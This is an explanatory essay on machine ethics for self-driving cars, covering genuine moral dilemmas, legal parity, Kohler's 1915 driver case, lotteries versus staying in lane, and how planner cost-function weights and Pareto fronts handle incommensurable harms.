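# Moral dilemmas for machines when every option causes harm and the law treats the options alike

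## What separates a genuine dilemma from a difficult calculation

Sometimes every manoeuvre available to a self-driving car will injure someone, and the software still has to select one. Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued about which one it should select and whether that question always has an answer. The hardest cases are those where the law gives no help because it treats all the options alike.

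Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a typical crash of this kind. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car carrying five passengers, none of whom has time to take the wheel. The collision would kill all five. Swerving onto the pavement would probably save them, but it would kill an elderly man walking there.

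Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, where it covers any choice this unpleasant. A moral requirement is something a person ought to do unless something more important stands in the way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a dilemma when morality requires two things of her and she can do either but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. If one does override the other, meaning that it outweighs it in the situation at hand, the conflict has a right answer, however painful. In a genuine dilemma, the person fails to do something she ought to have done, whatever she chooses.

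This makes genuine dilemmas rarer than disagreements. Someone who thinks that five lives outweigh one will say that the car should swerve, and someone who thinks that nobody may kill a bystander to save others will say that it should not, but both believe there is a right answer. Anyone who calls the truck case a genuine dilemma has to think that the duty to protect the passengers and the duty not to kill the pedestrian both apply, and that neither overrides the other.

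The usual example of a conflict that has an answer comes from Book I of Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates replies with the case of a friend who lends you a weapon, goes out of his mind, and then asks for it back. You owe him the weapon, but you also ought to protect people from harm, and here that duty plainly overrides the debt, especially as you can return the weapon once he recovers.

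The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 against fixed rankings of duties, such as one that always puts preventing harm above keeping a promise. If the harm is slight and the promise very important, keeping the promise should take priority. If Ross was right, which duty overrides the other depends on the situation. That makes it difficult to write a ranking in advance, which is roughly what a car's programmers have to do.

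Philosophers also disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory would leave none. Philosophers began to seriously challenge that assumption only about sixty years ago, and some still hold that the idea of a genuine dilemma leads to a contradiction.

### Harm on every side

Optimisation means choosing the option that scores best on a stated measure. In a self-driving car, the measure is usually a cost function, a formula that turns an option's expected effects into one number. The software searches for the option with the lowest number.

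Suppose a delivery car with nobody on board is driving down a street. A pedestrian steps off the kerb so close in front that the car will hit her whatever it does. The designers have given a bruise a harm score of 2, a broken leg 20 and a death 100. The software compares three manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Chance of a bruise | Chance of a broken leg | Chance of death | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
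| Brake in lane | 90% | 10% | 0% | 3.8 |
| Brake and steer left | 50% | 50% | 0% | 11 |
| Steer left without braking | 0% | 60% | 40% | 52 |

The expected harm is each injury's severity score multiplied by its probability, added up across the row. For braking in lane, that is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8. Any other scores that rise from bruise to broken leg to death would also favour braking in lane, because it gives the pedestrian the smallest chance of a broken leg or anything worse. All three manoeuvres injure her, yet nobody would call this a dilemma, so a dilemma requires more than harm from every option.

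Most real emergencies may be difficult calculations rather than genuine dilemmas. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car will have so little information, and be so tightly constrained by the physics of braking, that the best emergency stop is the answer to most of the supposed dilemmas. (The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about a runaway tram, in which saving five people means killing one.) Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, is less confident that braking is the safest choice. On a wet road, or with another vehicle close behind, stopping hard can be more dangerous than steering around the obstacle. This disagreement is about physical conditions such as grip and traffic, so if Lin is right, the calculation has to include more factors but may still have an answer.

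### Where a calculation can run out

A calculation can fail to give an answer because facts are missing, because the options score equally, or because there is no agreed scale for comparing the harms. The remedy depends on which of these problems has occurred, and one of them may have no remedy.

In another of Lin's cases, a self-driving car with one passenger is on a narrow cliff road when a school bus carrying 28 children comes round the bend, partly in the car's lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, which endangers the children, the bus driver and the passenger, 30 people in all. Or it can drive off the cliff and kill the passenger for certain. If each of the 30 has a one-in-three chance of dying in the collision, hitting the bus would cause ten expected deaths and driving off the cliff would cause one, so by this measure the car should drive off the cliff.

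Lin, however, assumes the one-in-three chance for the sake of argument. If the chance were one in a hundred, hitting the bus would cause only 0.3 expected deaths, and the car should brake. A designer who cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth does not know what the car should do, but better crash data might remove that ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not knowing which of two obligations prevails does not show that neither prevails.

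It can be hard for someone facing a choice to tell whether it is a genuine dilemma or a difficult calculation. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the fight, but he was also his mother's only consolation. Some philosophers think he was only uncertain about the consequences. In their view, he should have gone if he had known he would make a real difference to the war, and stayed if he had known he would make almost none. Others think the two obligations were equally strong and that no amount of information would have helped him.

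The two options score equally if the chance of death on the cliff road is exactly one in thirty, because hitting the bus then causes 30 × 1/30 = 1 expected death, the same as the cliff. This is no great difficulty for optimisation, since the software can take either option and the slightest change in the odds will break the tie. It is less clear that a coin toss is a decent way to decide who dies. Lin finds it troubling to leave a choice between lives to chance when there may be reasons, even distasteful ones, to prefer one.

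The lack of an agreed scale is a more basic problem. The arithmetic on the cliff road assumed that deaths add up, and that the certain death of one person can be weighed against a smaller risk spread over thirty. Someone could accept every number and still deny that the comparison settles what the car should do. Lin gives a sharper example, in which a car must swerve into one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider without a helmet would probably die, so a cost function that counts only injuries will send the car into the rider who took precautions. That penalises people for being careful, and it might encourage others to leave their helmets at home. Medical evidence can be used to estimate the injuries, but not to decide how much extra injury a designer should accept to avoid this unfairness. Lin's view is that it is up to people to stipulate such values and,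 ideally, to agree on them.

There may be a correct rate for weighing one harm against another that people have not yet found. If there is none, the options could be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Such cases are probably the most promising place to look for genuine dilemmas, but a dilemma also needs moral requirements on both sides. Two jobs can be incommensurable, for example, and nobody does wrong by taking either.

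None of this may show in the car's behaviour. A cost function assigns a number to every option, and the software picks the option with the lowest, using some rule to break ties. Whoever set the weights fixed how much fairness counts relative to injury, perhaps by leaving fairness out, which gives it a weight of zero. The car's choice is therefore no evidence that the conflict had a right answer.

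### When the law treats the options alike

Drivers do not usually have to work all this out for themselves, because the law has already ruled out most of the options. But sometimes the law does not narrow the choice in this way. Legal parity means that every option still under consideration has the same legal consequence. It can arise in three ways.

Every option may be unlawful but excused. Criminal lawyers in many countries distinguish a justification, which makes an otherwise forbidden act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but spares the person punishment. Suppose a driver can save her own life only by swerving left or right, and either way she will kill a pedestrian. If she swerves, she acts unlawfully under German law whichever pedestrian she kills, but the law excuses her either way because her own life was at stake, provided she did not cause the danger herself.

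In some cases, every option is lawful. If five patients in equally urgent need reach a hospital with two free ventilators, a doctor can treat only two. The prevailing view among German criminal lawyers is that the doctor may lawfully treat any two, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

In other cases, the law may not address the choice. Germany's 2021 statute on autonomous driving forbids software to weigh human lives by personal characteristics, but it contains no general rule on whether a car should hit one person to avoid hitting five.

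Two options that the law treats alike can still differ morally. If the pedestrian on the driver's left is carrying a baby, German law still excuses either swerve, but almost everyone would think it mattered morally which way she went. Courts may treat two acts alike because they doubt that punishment would do any good, or that anyone could have obeyed a stricter rule in such a moment. Neither doubt shows that the outcomes are equally bad. So even when the law treats the options alike, the choice can be a calculation with an easy answer, and whether it is a genuine dilemma has to be argued on moral grounds.

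### Reflexes and programs

A self-driving car's sensors repeatedly detect what is around it, and its software predicts where the moving things will go. The planner then scores a set of candidate paths with a cost function and selects the path with the lowest total. The cost function in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) has separate terms for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and areas that traffic rules put off limits. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) predict each road user's movements as a spread of probabilities. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision and use a weight to balance it against other drawbacks, such as lost travel time. They note that the vehicle's designer currently bears most of the responsibility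 for striking that balance. Neither planner needs a separate procedure for tragic cases, because the formula that ranks two ways of overtaking a cyclist could also rank two ways of crashing.

A human driver facing the oncoming truck would have no such formula and little time to react, which Lin puts at one or two seconds in a typical accident. Some simulator experiments suggest that a person who has been reading or napping needs up to 40 seconds to regain a grasp of the situation, so the car cannot simply hand back control. A startled driver who swerves the wrong way and kills someone will probably not face prosecution, because the reaction involved no forethought, malice or negligence. Programmers and manufacturers do not have the excuse of surprise, since they make their choice under no real time pressure. Lin concludes that they have a responsibility to make a better choice than the driver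 would have.

Nyholm and Smids similarly conclude that the moral decision is made before the crash, when people plan how the car should respond to crashes of this type. The car's split-second manoeuvre only carries out that plan. The planning also differs from the choice in the trolley problem, where a single person on the spot knows exactly who will die. The planners work in groups, rely on probabilities, and write a policy for strangers, any of whom might be the passenger in one crash and the pedestrian in another. Nyholm and Smids argue that the planners can't avoid the decision by leaving such crashes out of the program, because that would mean knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic.

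People can plan a vehicle's decisions in advance without fixing every weight. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a system in which a language model retunes the planner's cost function whenever the vehicle enters a new scenario or receives a new request. People still design the terms of the formula and decide to let a language model adjust the weights, but they can no longer say exactly which weights will apply at the moment of a crash.

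## Kohler's driver, who can only choose which person to kill

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who can no longer stop his car in time but can still steer. One person is straight ahead, one is to the left and one is to the right, and none of them can get out of the way, so the driver can only choose which one to kill. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for killing the person he steered into, when somebody else would have died if he had gone straight, and answered "certainly not".

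Kohler was discussing necessity, the legal doctrine that justifies or excuses harm done to avert another harm in an emergency. His answer is the same whichever way the driver turns, which makes the case an early example of legal parity. But Kohler was asking whether the state should punish the driver for something he had already done. His answer is little help to a programmer, who has to decide beforehand where the car will go and cannot choose a path just by knowing that no court would punish any of the options.

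The novelist William Styron put a mother in a similar position in *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die, and says both will die if she refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this case symmetrical because the same moral rule requires two incompatible actions. When Socrates' friend asks for his weapon back, two different rules conflict, and one can override the other. Sophie has only one rule, to save her child, and it applies equally to both children, so neither child's claim overrides the other's. For Kohler's driver, the rule against killing applies equally to all three people in front of the car.

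The two cases differ in what happens if the person refuses to choose. Sophie would lose both children, which gives her a compelling reason to pick one. The driver who leaves the wheel alone still kills only one person. Lin describes a self-driving car in a situation closer to Sophie's. It can swerve left into an 8-year-old girl or right into an 80-year-old woman, and if it does neither, it will kill both.

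Sophie is not to blame for having to choose, and presumably neither is the driver. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets aside cases in which people are to blame, for example by knowingly making conflicting promises. Such people may do wrong whatever they do next, but only because they did something wrong first. If Kohler's driver could not stop because he was speeding, his mistake was speeding. Likewise, if a self-driving car takes a blind bend too fast, its designers made the mistake.

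### How the contradiction arises

So far the driver's position is dreadful but not contradictory. It can be true both that he ought to spare one person and that he ought to spare another, even if he cannot do both. The rule against killing is not inconsistent in itself either. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus suggested calling a set of rules consistent if people can always obey all of them in some possible world, and a world in which every car could stop in time might be one. A contradiction arises only when general principles about duty are added, and there are two well-known ways to do this.

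Both are easier to follow with two people, so suppose the car can no longer turn right, which leaves Anna straight ahead and Ben on the left. Let A stand for "the driver spares Anna" and B for "the driver spares Ben". O(A) means the driver ought to spare Anna, and ¬ means "not".

One argument relies on deontic consistency, the principle that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. It also relies on the principle that whatever an obligatory act necessitates is obligatory too.

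1. The driver ought to spare Anna: O(A).
2. The driver ought to spare Ben: O(B).
3. He cannot spare both, so sparing Ben necessitates not sparing Anna.
4. Whatever an obligatory act necessitates is obligatory, so by lines 2 and 3 he ought not to spare Anna: O(¬A).
5. By deontic consistency, line 1 means that it is not the case that he ought not to spare Anna: ¬O(¬A).

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

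The other argument relies on "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do something they cannot do. It also relies on agglomeration, the principle that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.

1. The driver ought to spare Anna: O(A).
2. The driver ought to spare Ben: O(B).
3. He cannot spare both.
4. By agglomeration, lines 1 and 2 mean that he ought to spare both: O(A and B).
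5. By "ought implies can", line 3 means that it is not the case that he ought to spare both: ¬O(A and B).

Again, lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

This makes the case a paradox in the strict sense, not just a tragedy. A moral paradox is a contradiction, or some other unacceptable conclusion, that follows from moral premises which each seem true. The duties to spare Anna and to spare Ben both seem real, and few people who had never heard of Kohler's driver would dispute any of the four principles. But in each argument, at least one premise or principle must be false.

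### Ways out

Most of the debate has been about the argument from agglomeration. Bernard Williams in 1965 and Bas van Fraassen in 1973 kept the dilemma and rejected agglomeration. On their view, the driver ought to spare Anna and ought to spare Ben, but has no duty to spare both. E. J. Lemmon had instead rejected "ought implies can" in 1962. On his view, a duty can remain in force even when nobody can carry it out. Earl Conee, Michael Zimmerman and McConnell think genuine dilemmas do not exist.

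Giving up agglomeration does not answer the argument from deontic consistency, though it looks like the smallest sacrifice. That argument's principles are harder to doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lemmon himself thought that without deontic consistency, a logic of duty would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Defenders of dilemmas therefore commonly reject the argument's other principle, that if an act is obligatory, so is whatever it necessitates. There is some independent reason to doubt this principle, since you can help the victim of a robbery only if there has been a robbery, but it does not follow that there ought to have been one. Similarly, even if the driver ought to spare Ben and can do so only by hitting Anna, perhaps it is false that he ought to hit Anna.

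Kohler's original version, with three paths open, poses less of a problem for Williams and van Fraassen. There the driver can spare any two of the three people, so no single duty rules out any other. To show that he ought to hit the person on the right, one must first combine his duties to the other two people into a single duty, which is agglomeration. Anyone who rejects agglomeration can therefore reject both arguments.

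People who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist can say that Sartre's student did not know which of his duties was stronger, much as historians, in McConnell's comparison, may not know which of two hypotheses is correct. But Kohler's driver has nothing left to find out, because the three people differ only in where they are standing. For the same reason, the Kantian proposal for self-driving cars in *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) does not seem to help him. It would hold machines only to duties of justice, and Kant called an action just if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. That test does not seem to favour any of the three.

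### Sparing all but one

Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist have a better answer to symmetrical cases. They can say that the duty is disjunctive, of the form "do this or do that". Sophie ought to save one child or the other, and the driver ought to spare everyone but one. Zimmerman takes this view, which is natural in other settings. If a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, few would say that she does wrong whichever one she saves.

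But Kohler's driver runs somebody over, while the swimmer only fails to save somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which morality requires more than one of the available acts, from prohibition dilemmas, in which it forbids all of them. It counts Sophie's choice as a prohibition dilemma, and the driver's choice has the same form. Some philosophers find the disjunctive answer less convincing for dilemmas of this kind.

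A person facing a choice between two killings can usually escape it by refusing to do either. In *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Rajczi (2002) argues that many people reject dilemmas because they think absolute prohibitions cover only what people freely do, not what they allow to happen, so doing nothing is always a way out. Kohler's driver does not have this way out. Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the trolley debate, held that the driver of a runaway tram kills whoever is on the track he takes. The same seems true of a motorist who holds the wheel straight. He cannot avoid killing, but he is free to choose whom he kills, so the objection that he is not acting freely is only half right.

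Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in another encyclopedia entry called *Moral Dilemmas*, describes how defenders of dilemmas argue that there is a real requirement on each side by asking whether neglecting it would be wrong if nothing conflicted with it. The driver would plainly do wrong if he ran Anna over when the road to the left was empty, or Ben when the road ahead was empty. An opponent can answer that the requirement to spare Anna disappears once Ben is in the way. But Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that an outweighed requirement can keep some of its force, much as a physical force still acts on an object when a stronger force opposes it. If so, it is difficult to see why a requirement should disappear when the one it conflicts with is only equally strong.

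Both sides agree that the driver should kill only one person, and neither has a reason to prefer any of the three. They disagree about whether he has wronged the person he hits, but this doesn't affect where he should steer.

### Staying in lane or drawing lots

A planner in Kohler's situation would score all three paths equally. This looks like a tie rather than a case of incommensurable options, since a slightly better chance of survival on one path would surely settle the choice. Any choice is acceptable in a tie, but how the software chooses still matters, because a manufacturer installs the same rule in every car, and over many crashes that rule determines who bears the risk.

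Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who ask for equal treatment want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics do not influence the choice. Several rules meet this standard, so it does not tell a designer which one to use. A car is impartial if it always stays on course, always swerves right, alternates between staying and swerving, or draws lots.

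Paulo and colleagues then asked people about cars with faulty brakes that would hit either a child or an elderly person, either a doctor or a homeless person, or either a man or a woman. Participants could favour one of the two or choose an impartial rule, which, depending on the version, was to choose at random, alternate or stay on course. They mainly preferred impartiality, and found staying on course the most attractive way to achieve it. Earlier experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara had found that people were less outraged by cars that killed at random than by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the impartiality appealed to people in those experiments, not the randomness.

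There are also practical reasons for a fixed default. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) treats the traffic code as the way road users settle conflicting claims in normal driving. If a car abandons the code in an emergency, the person who comes off worse can ask whether that was fair, possibly in court. The car should also avoid endangering people who had no part in the events that led to the crash, since they may not know about the risk or have agreed to it. A ban on driving onto the pavement is one rule that protects them. That is a good reason not to steer at somebody on the pavement, but if one of the three people is there, their situations are no longer alike. If all three are standing in the road, the main remaining reason to stay in lane is that other people expect it.

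Staying in lane also puts the whole risk on whoever is in the lane. Road workers and people who have to cross busy roads on foot every day will be there more often than others, so the risk falls unequally, even though this may look fair before anyone knows who will be in the lane.

Staying on course by default fails badly in cases like Sophie's. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car heading for a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill the child, swerving right would kill the mother, and going straight on would kill both. A car that always stays on course kills two people when it could have killed one. Drawing lots among all three paths also kills both one time in three, for an average of (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 deaths. The sensible procedure is to rule out the path that kills both and draw lots between the other two, as Paulo and colleagues also suggest.

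The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2017), in *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* ("Delivering the Computer from Evil"), argues that drawing lots is the only ethically acceptable answer to the trolley problem, even when one track has more people on it. In his view, programming software to rank lives makes it rank what people themselves refuse to rank. A learning machine picks up the words "good" and "evil" from human data without knowing good and evil, yet people will judge its choices by human morality. Grinbaum says drawing lots is the only procedure that is neither good nor bad, so a machine that uses it can escape that judgement. Grinbaum (2020) adds that the ability to remove a machine from human judgement in this way, by making it less transparent, is an essential value in machine ethics.

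Grinbaum's model is a story from the Book of Joshua, as the Talmud retells it. The Israelites have lost a battle because one of them took forbidden spoils, and Joshua asks God who it was. God replies, "Am I an informer?" and tells him to cast lots. The lot falls on a man called Achan, who protests that it could just as well have fallen on Joshua. Joshua answers that the tribes will also divide the land by lot, and Achan confesses. In Grinbaum's reading, Achan has understood that trust in the procedure is at stake, not his own life. The parallel with a crash is imperfect, since Achan was guilty and nobody in front of Kohler's car is. The division of the land is a closer parallel, because those lots decide between people with equal claims.

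In *Randomness*, a discussion published by the French telecoms company Orange, Frédéric Serval, who manages a data analysis department at Lego, objected to Grinbaum that computers generate only pseudo-random numbers, and that the same code will give the same sequence on a colleague's machine. Grinbaum replied that apparent randomness is enough if users think the choice is random. Serval wondered whether this was asking for faith. Relying on that belief seems fragile, because investigators will examine the software after a fatal crash, and relatives may then learn that the draw was only pseudo-random. Grinbaum also conceded that people often find random draws unacceptable and even unfair, although he thought this was slowly changing.

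Lin's worry that chance ignores the reasons for preferring one life to another hardly applies to Kohler's case, where there are no such reasons. The worry is much stronger when the numbers are unequal, because a fair coin gives five people on one track no better chance than the one person on the other. *Recognize Everyone’s Interests* (Scharding, 2020) argues that killing one person to avoid killing several, on the basis of numbers alone, disrespects the humanity of the one, which is also a common objection to offsetting lives. Scharding would instead divide the risk among everyone exposed to it, so that the car will probably, but not automatically, kill fewer people. One way is to give each of the six people one lottery ticket and spare the group that holds the winning ticket, so that the five survive five times out of six. In Kohler's case, dividing the risk equally gives each person a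 one-in-three chance of dying.

As an article in Vice pointed out, people still have to choose the policy of using a lottery. So even if Grinbaum is right that a lottery puts the machine beyond moral judgement, the designers who installed it are still answerable for it.

### What the driver still owes

Suppose the driver steers left and kills Ben. Most people would expect him to feel terrible, and would think worse of him if he did not. Moral residue is the regret, apology or compensation still owed after a choice that wronged someone. Williams and Marcus used it to argue that dilemmas are real. Sophie would feel guilty whichever child she gave up, and her guilt would be appropriate either way. If guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong, Sophie does wrong whatever she chooses.

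McConnell replies that the feeling may be regret rather than remorse. Remorse includes the belief that one has done something wrong, while regret requires only that something bad has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, but she has no reason to think that she did wrong. Anyone who insists that Sophie ought to feel remorse is already assuming that Sophie did wrong.

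Even guilt can make sense without wrongdoing. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man called Bill is driving safely within the speed limit when a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill could not have seen him coming. Yet it would be disturbing to hear Bill say that he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. Like Bill, Kohler's driver could not avoid killing someone, but he did choose who died. His guilt would be understandable whether or not he faced a genuine dilemma, so it doesn't prove that he did.

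It is less clear who could owe anything when software picked the victim. In *Automatiser les théories morales* ("Automating Moral Theories"), Gibert (2021) draws on work by Rodogno and Nørskov to say that a self-driving car cannot apologise to the victims' parents, because robots have no command of the language of reasons and cannot justify what they did. Language models can now produce both reasons and apologies fluently, and a manufacturer could easily put one in a car. But an apology also needs somebody to take responsibility. Gibert thinks it absurd to hold such a system morally responsible, but perfectly legitimate to hold its programmers responsible.

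Those people chose a rule, perhaps years earlier, without ever choosing Ben. If Kohler's case is a tie, their rule may have been as good as any other, so it is hard to say what they should feel remorse for. The passenger is more like Bill, having had a part in the death without deciding anything.

It is easier to say who owes an apology and compensation than who should feel remorse, because people can owe them without having done wrong. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down. A manufacturer could likewise owe Ben's family an explanation and compensation, even if morality required only sparing everyone but one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a group can have duties only if it has, or should have, a central point for making decisions. A carmaker has one, but the loose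 collection of suppliers, regulators and passengers who also contributed to the crash probably does not.

The carmaker's explanation to a victim's family would depend on the rule it had chosen. If the rule was to stay in lane, the company could say that the car would have done the same whoever had been standing there. If the rule was a random draw, the company could tell Ben's family only that he had been unlucky, and it would need records good enough to convince them that the draw had been fair.

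## A planner that weighs its passenger against a pedestrian

The three people in front of Kohler's car were alike, so a planner would give his options equal scores. In most crashes the people at risk differ, as when one is a passenger and another a pedestrian, and the manoeuvre that is safest for the passenger may be the most dangerous for the pedestrian. A planner can rank such manoeuvres only if its cost function specifies how to weigh one person's risk against the other's.

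Planners constantly make trade-offs in ordinary driving, though mostly between less serious things. A typical planner rates each candidate path for safety, comfort and progress, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of 7 to the time left before a predicted collision, 5 to progress along the route and 2 to comfort. Dividing the sum by 14, the total of the weights, gives each path a score between 0 and 1. A path's cost is the negative of its score, so the path with the highest score has the lowest cost.

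Suppose a car is behind a cyclist and can either overtake or wait. The marks in the table below are invented. The last two columns combine them, first with the *Mosaic* weights and then with weights of 5, 5 and 2. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), the NAVSIM benchmark uses the second set to grade planners.

| Path | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score with weights 7, 5, 2 | Score with weights 5, 5, 2 |
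|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The car waits under the first set of weights and overtakes under the second, although nothing about the cyclist has changed.

Engineers normally set these weights. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes how they test values in different scenarios, looking for ones that make the planner reliable in many driving conditions. Nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear how much risk. Yet the values can greatly affect the planner's choices. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that when the weight on progress was halved, the planner kept its original choice of path only 69% of the time.

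Engineers can also let a neural network or the passenger help set the weights. In *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026), a small neural network produces the weights, although people still fix a multiplier that emphasises safety. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* lets passengers ask for a quicker ride or mention that they feel dizzy, and the new weights take effect only after they approve a plain-language description of the change. Passengers cannot change the very heavy penalty on paths with more than a 5% chance of collision.

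Many planners do not let comfort or progress make up for a collision. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that terms added together in a formula can be traded off against each other, while a term that multiplies the whole score works as a veto, because a zero makes the total zero. NAVSIM applies its veto to collisions that are the car's fault, so its score already includes a judgement about blame. *FlowR2A* (2026) lists the collisions that count as hitting something in front, hitting a stopped object, or hitting something sideways while the car is straddling lanes or has left the drivable area.

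A veto on collisions cannot rank the options when every path ends in one. The *Mosaic* software rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. If it rejects them all, it brakes hard in a straight line without applying the same check to that manoeuvre. The planner in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) penalises a predicted collision more heavily the earlier it occurs, so it can rank crashes by when they happen. Neither method distinguishes harm to the passenger from harm to the pedestrian.

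### Setting one person's risk against another's

To distinguish between options that the law treats alike, a cost function needs a term for each person's risk. Suppose a pedestrian has stepped into the road and the car can only steer into a wall, which is dangerous for the passenger, or brake in its lane, which is dangerous for the pedestrian. The law allows either.

| Option | Passenger's risk of death | Pedestrian's risk of death |
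|---|---|---|
| A: steer into the wall | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B: brake in lane | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the passenger's risk, and let 1 − w be the weight on the pedestrian's.

- Cost of A = 0.30w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.02 + 0.28w
- Cost of B = 0.02w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 − 0.23w

The two options score the same when 0.51w = 0.23, or when w is about 0.451. If the weight on the passenger is lower than that, the planner chooses A and the car hits the wall, and if it is higher, the planner chooses B and the car brakes in lane.

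Moving from A to B lowers the passenger's risk by 28 percentage points and raises the pedestrian's by 23. The car should therefore choose B unless the pedestrian's risk counts at least about 22% more than the passenger's (28/23 ≈ 1.22).

Equal weighting is a moral position, even if it seems the natural starting point. With w at 0.5, every death counts the same, and the car brakes in lane because braking (B) causes 0.27 expected deaths and hitting the wall (A) causes 0.32. Some people would reject equal weights. They might say the pedestrian's risk should count for more because the passenger chose to ride in the car and benefits from the trip, while the pedestrian did neither. If they make it count a quarter more, w falls to 0.444 and the car hits the wall. The arithmetic doesn't justify either weight, and neither would better crash data, which would improve only the four risk estimates.

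### Options that are neither better nor equal

Some people who look at the table will say that neither option is better, but they may not mean that A and B are equally good. They may think the two are incommensurable, which standard decision theory rules out. Its completeness axiom holds that for any two options, either one is better than the other or they are equally good.

The small-improvement test is the usual way to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) illustrates it with desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. Whipped cream then makes the pie a bit tastier. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would now be tastier than the sorbet. If the taster still finds neither tastier, the original two were not equally tasty.

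We can run the same test on the crash by lowering the passenger's risk in option A from 0.30 to 0.29, perhaps with a better airbag, and calling the improved option A+.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. By lines 2, 3 and 4, A and B are not equally good, and by line 1 neither is better, so they are incommensurable.

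Line 2 is hard to deny, since A+ is safer for the passenger and no worse for the pedestrian. Lines 1 and 3 are more controversial. Anyone who counts only deaths will say that B is better than both A and A+, because even A+ causes 0.31 expected deaths and B causes 0.27. But someone else might think the car owes different things to a passenger who has entrusted her life to it and a pedestrian who never agreed to the danger. A change of one percentage point could easily seem too small to settle how their claims compare. If this person is right, the crash looks like a genuine dilemma.

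No value of w reproduces that judgement. The planner ranks A first for any weight below 0.451 and B first for any weight above it. The two tie at exactly 0.451, and there the improvement breaks the tie. The cost of A+ is 0.02 + 0.27w, or 0.142 at that weight, while B still costs 0.146, so the car takes A+. The person who finds the options incommensurable would remain undecided. Any formula that turns each option into a single number has the same problem. Two numbers are either equal or one is smaller, so a weighted sum satisfies completeness even if the values behind it do not.

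### What a list of the best trade-offs leaves out

Instead of fixing a weight at the start, engineers can have the software list every option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so A+ dominates A. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is safer for the pedestrian and B is safer for the passenger. This list is called the Pareto front.

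The front contains A and B whether they are incommensurable or exactly tied. Replacing A with A+ does not distinguish the two cases, because the front then contains A+ and B either way. The front can even include options that nobody would seriously consider. Suppose option C cuts the passenger's risk to 0.01 and raises the pedestrian's to 0.95. It belongs on the front because nothing else is as safe for the passenger, yet few people would hesitate between B and C. Wang's starker example pairs preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake, and an algorithm that only removes dominated options has to keep both.

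Wang concludes that AI agents built as optimisers cannot tell incommensurable options from equal ones, and calls this the Identification Problem. Measuring a model's uncertainty does not solve it. If a learned planner gives two paths a probability of 50% each, the options may be equal or incommensurable, or the model may lack information.

Language models look like an exception because they can readily write that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that a language model is predicting text, not choosing between real options, even when it can act directly. That is debatable, but the planner in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* would have the problem either way. Its language model has to supply a whole number for each weight, and the planner then adds up the weighted terms as usual, so any reservations in the model's written explanation don't affect the path.

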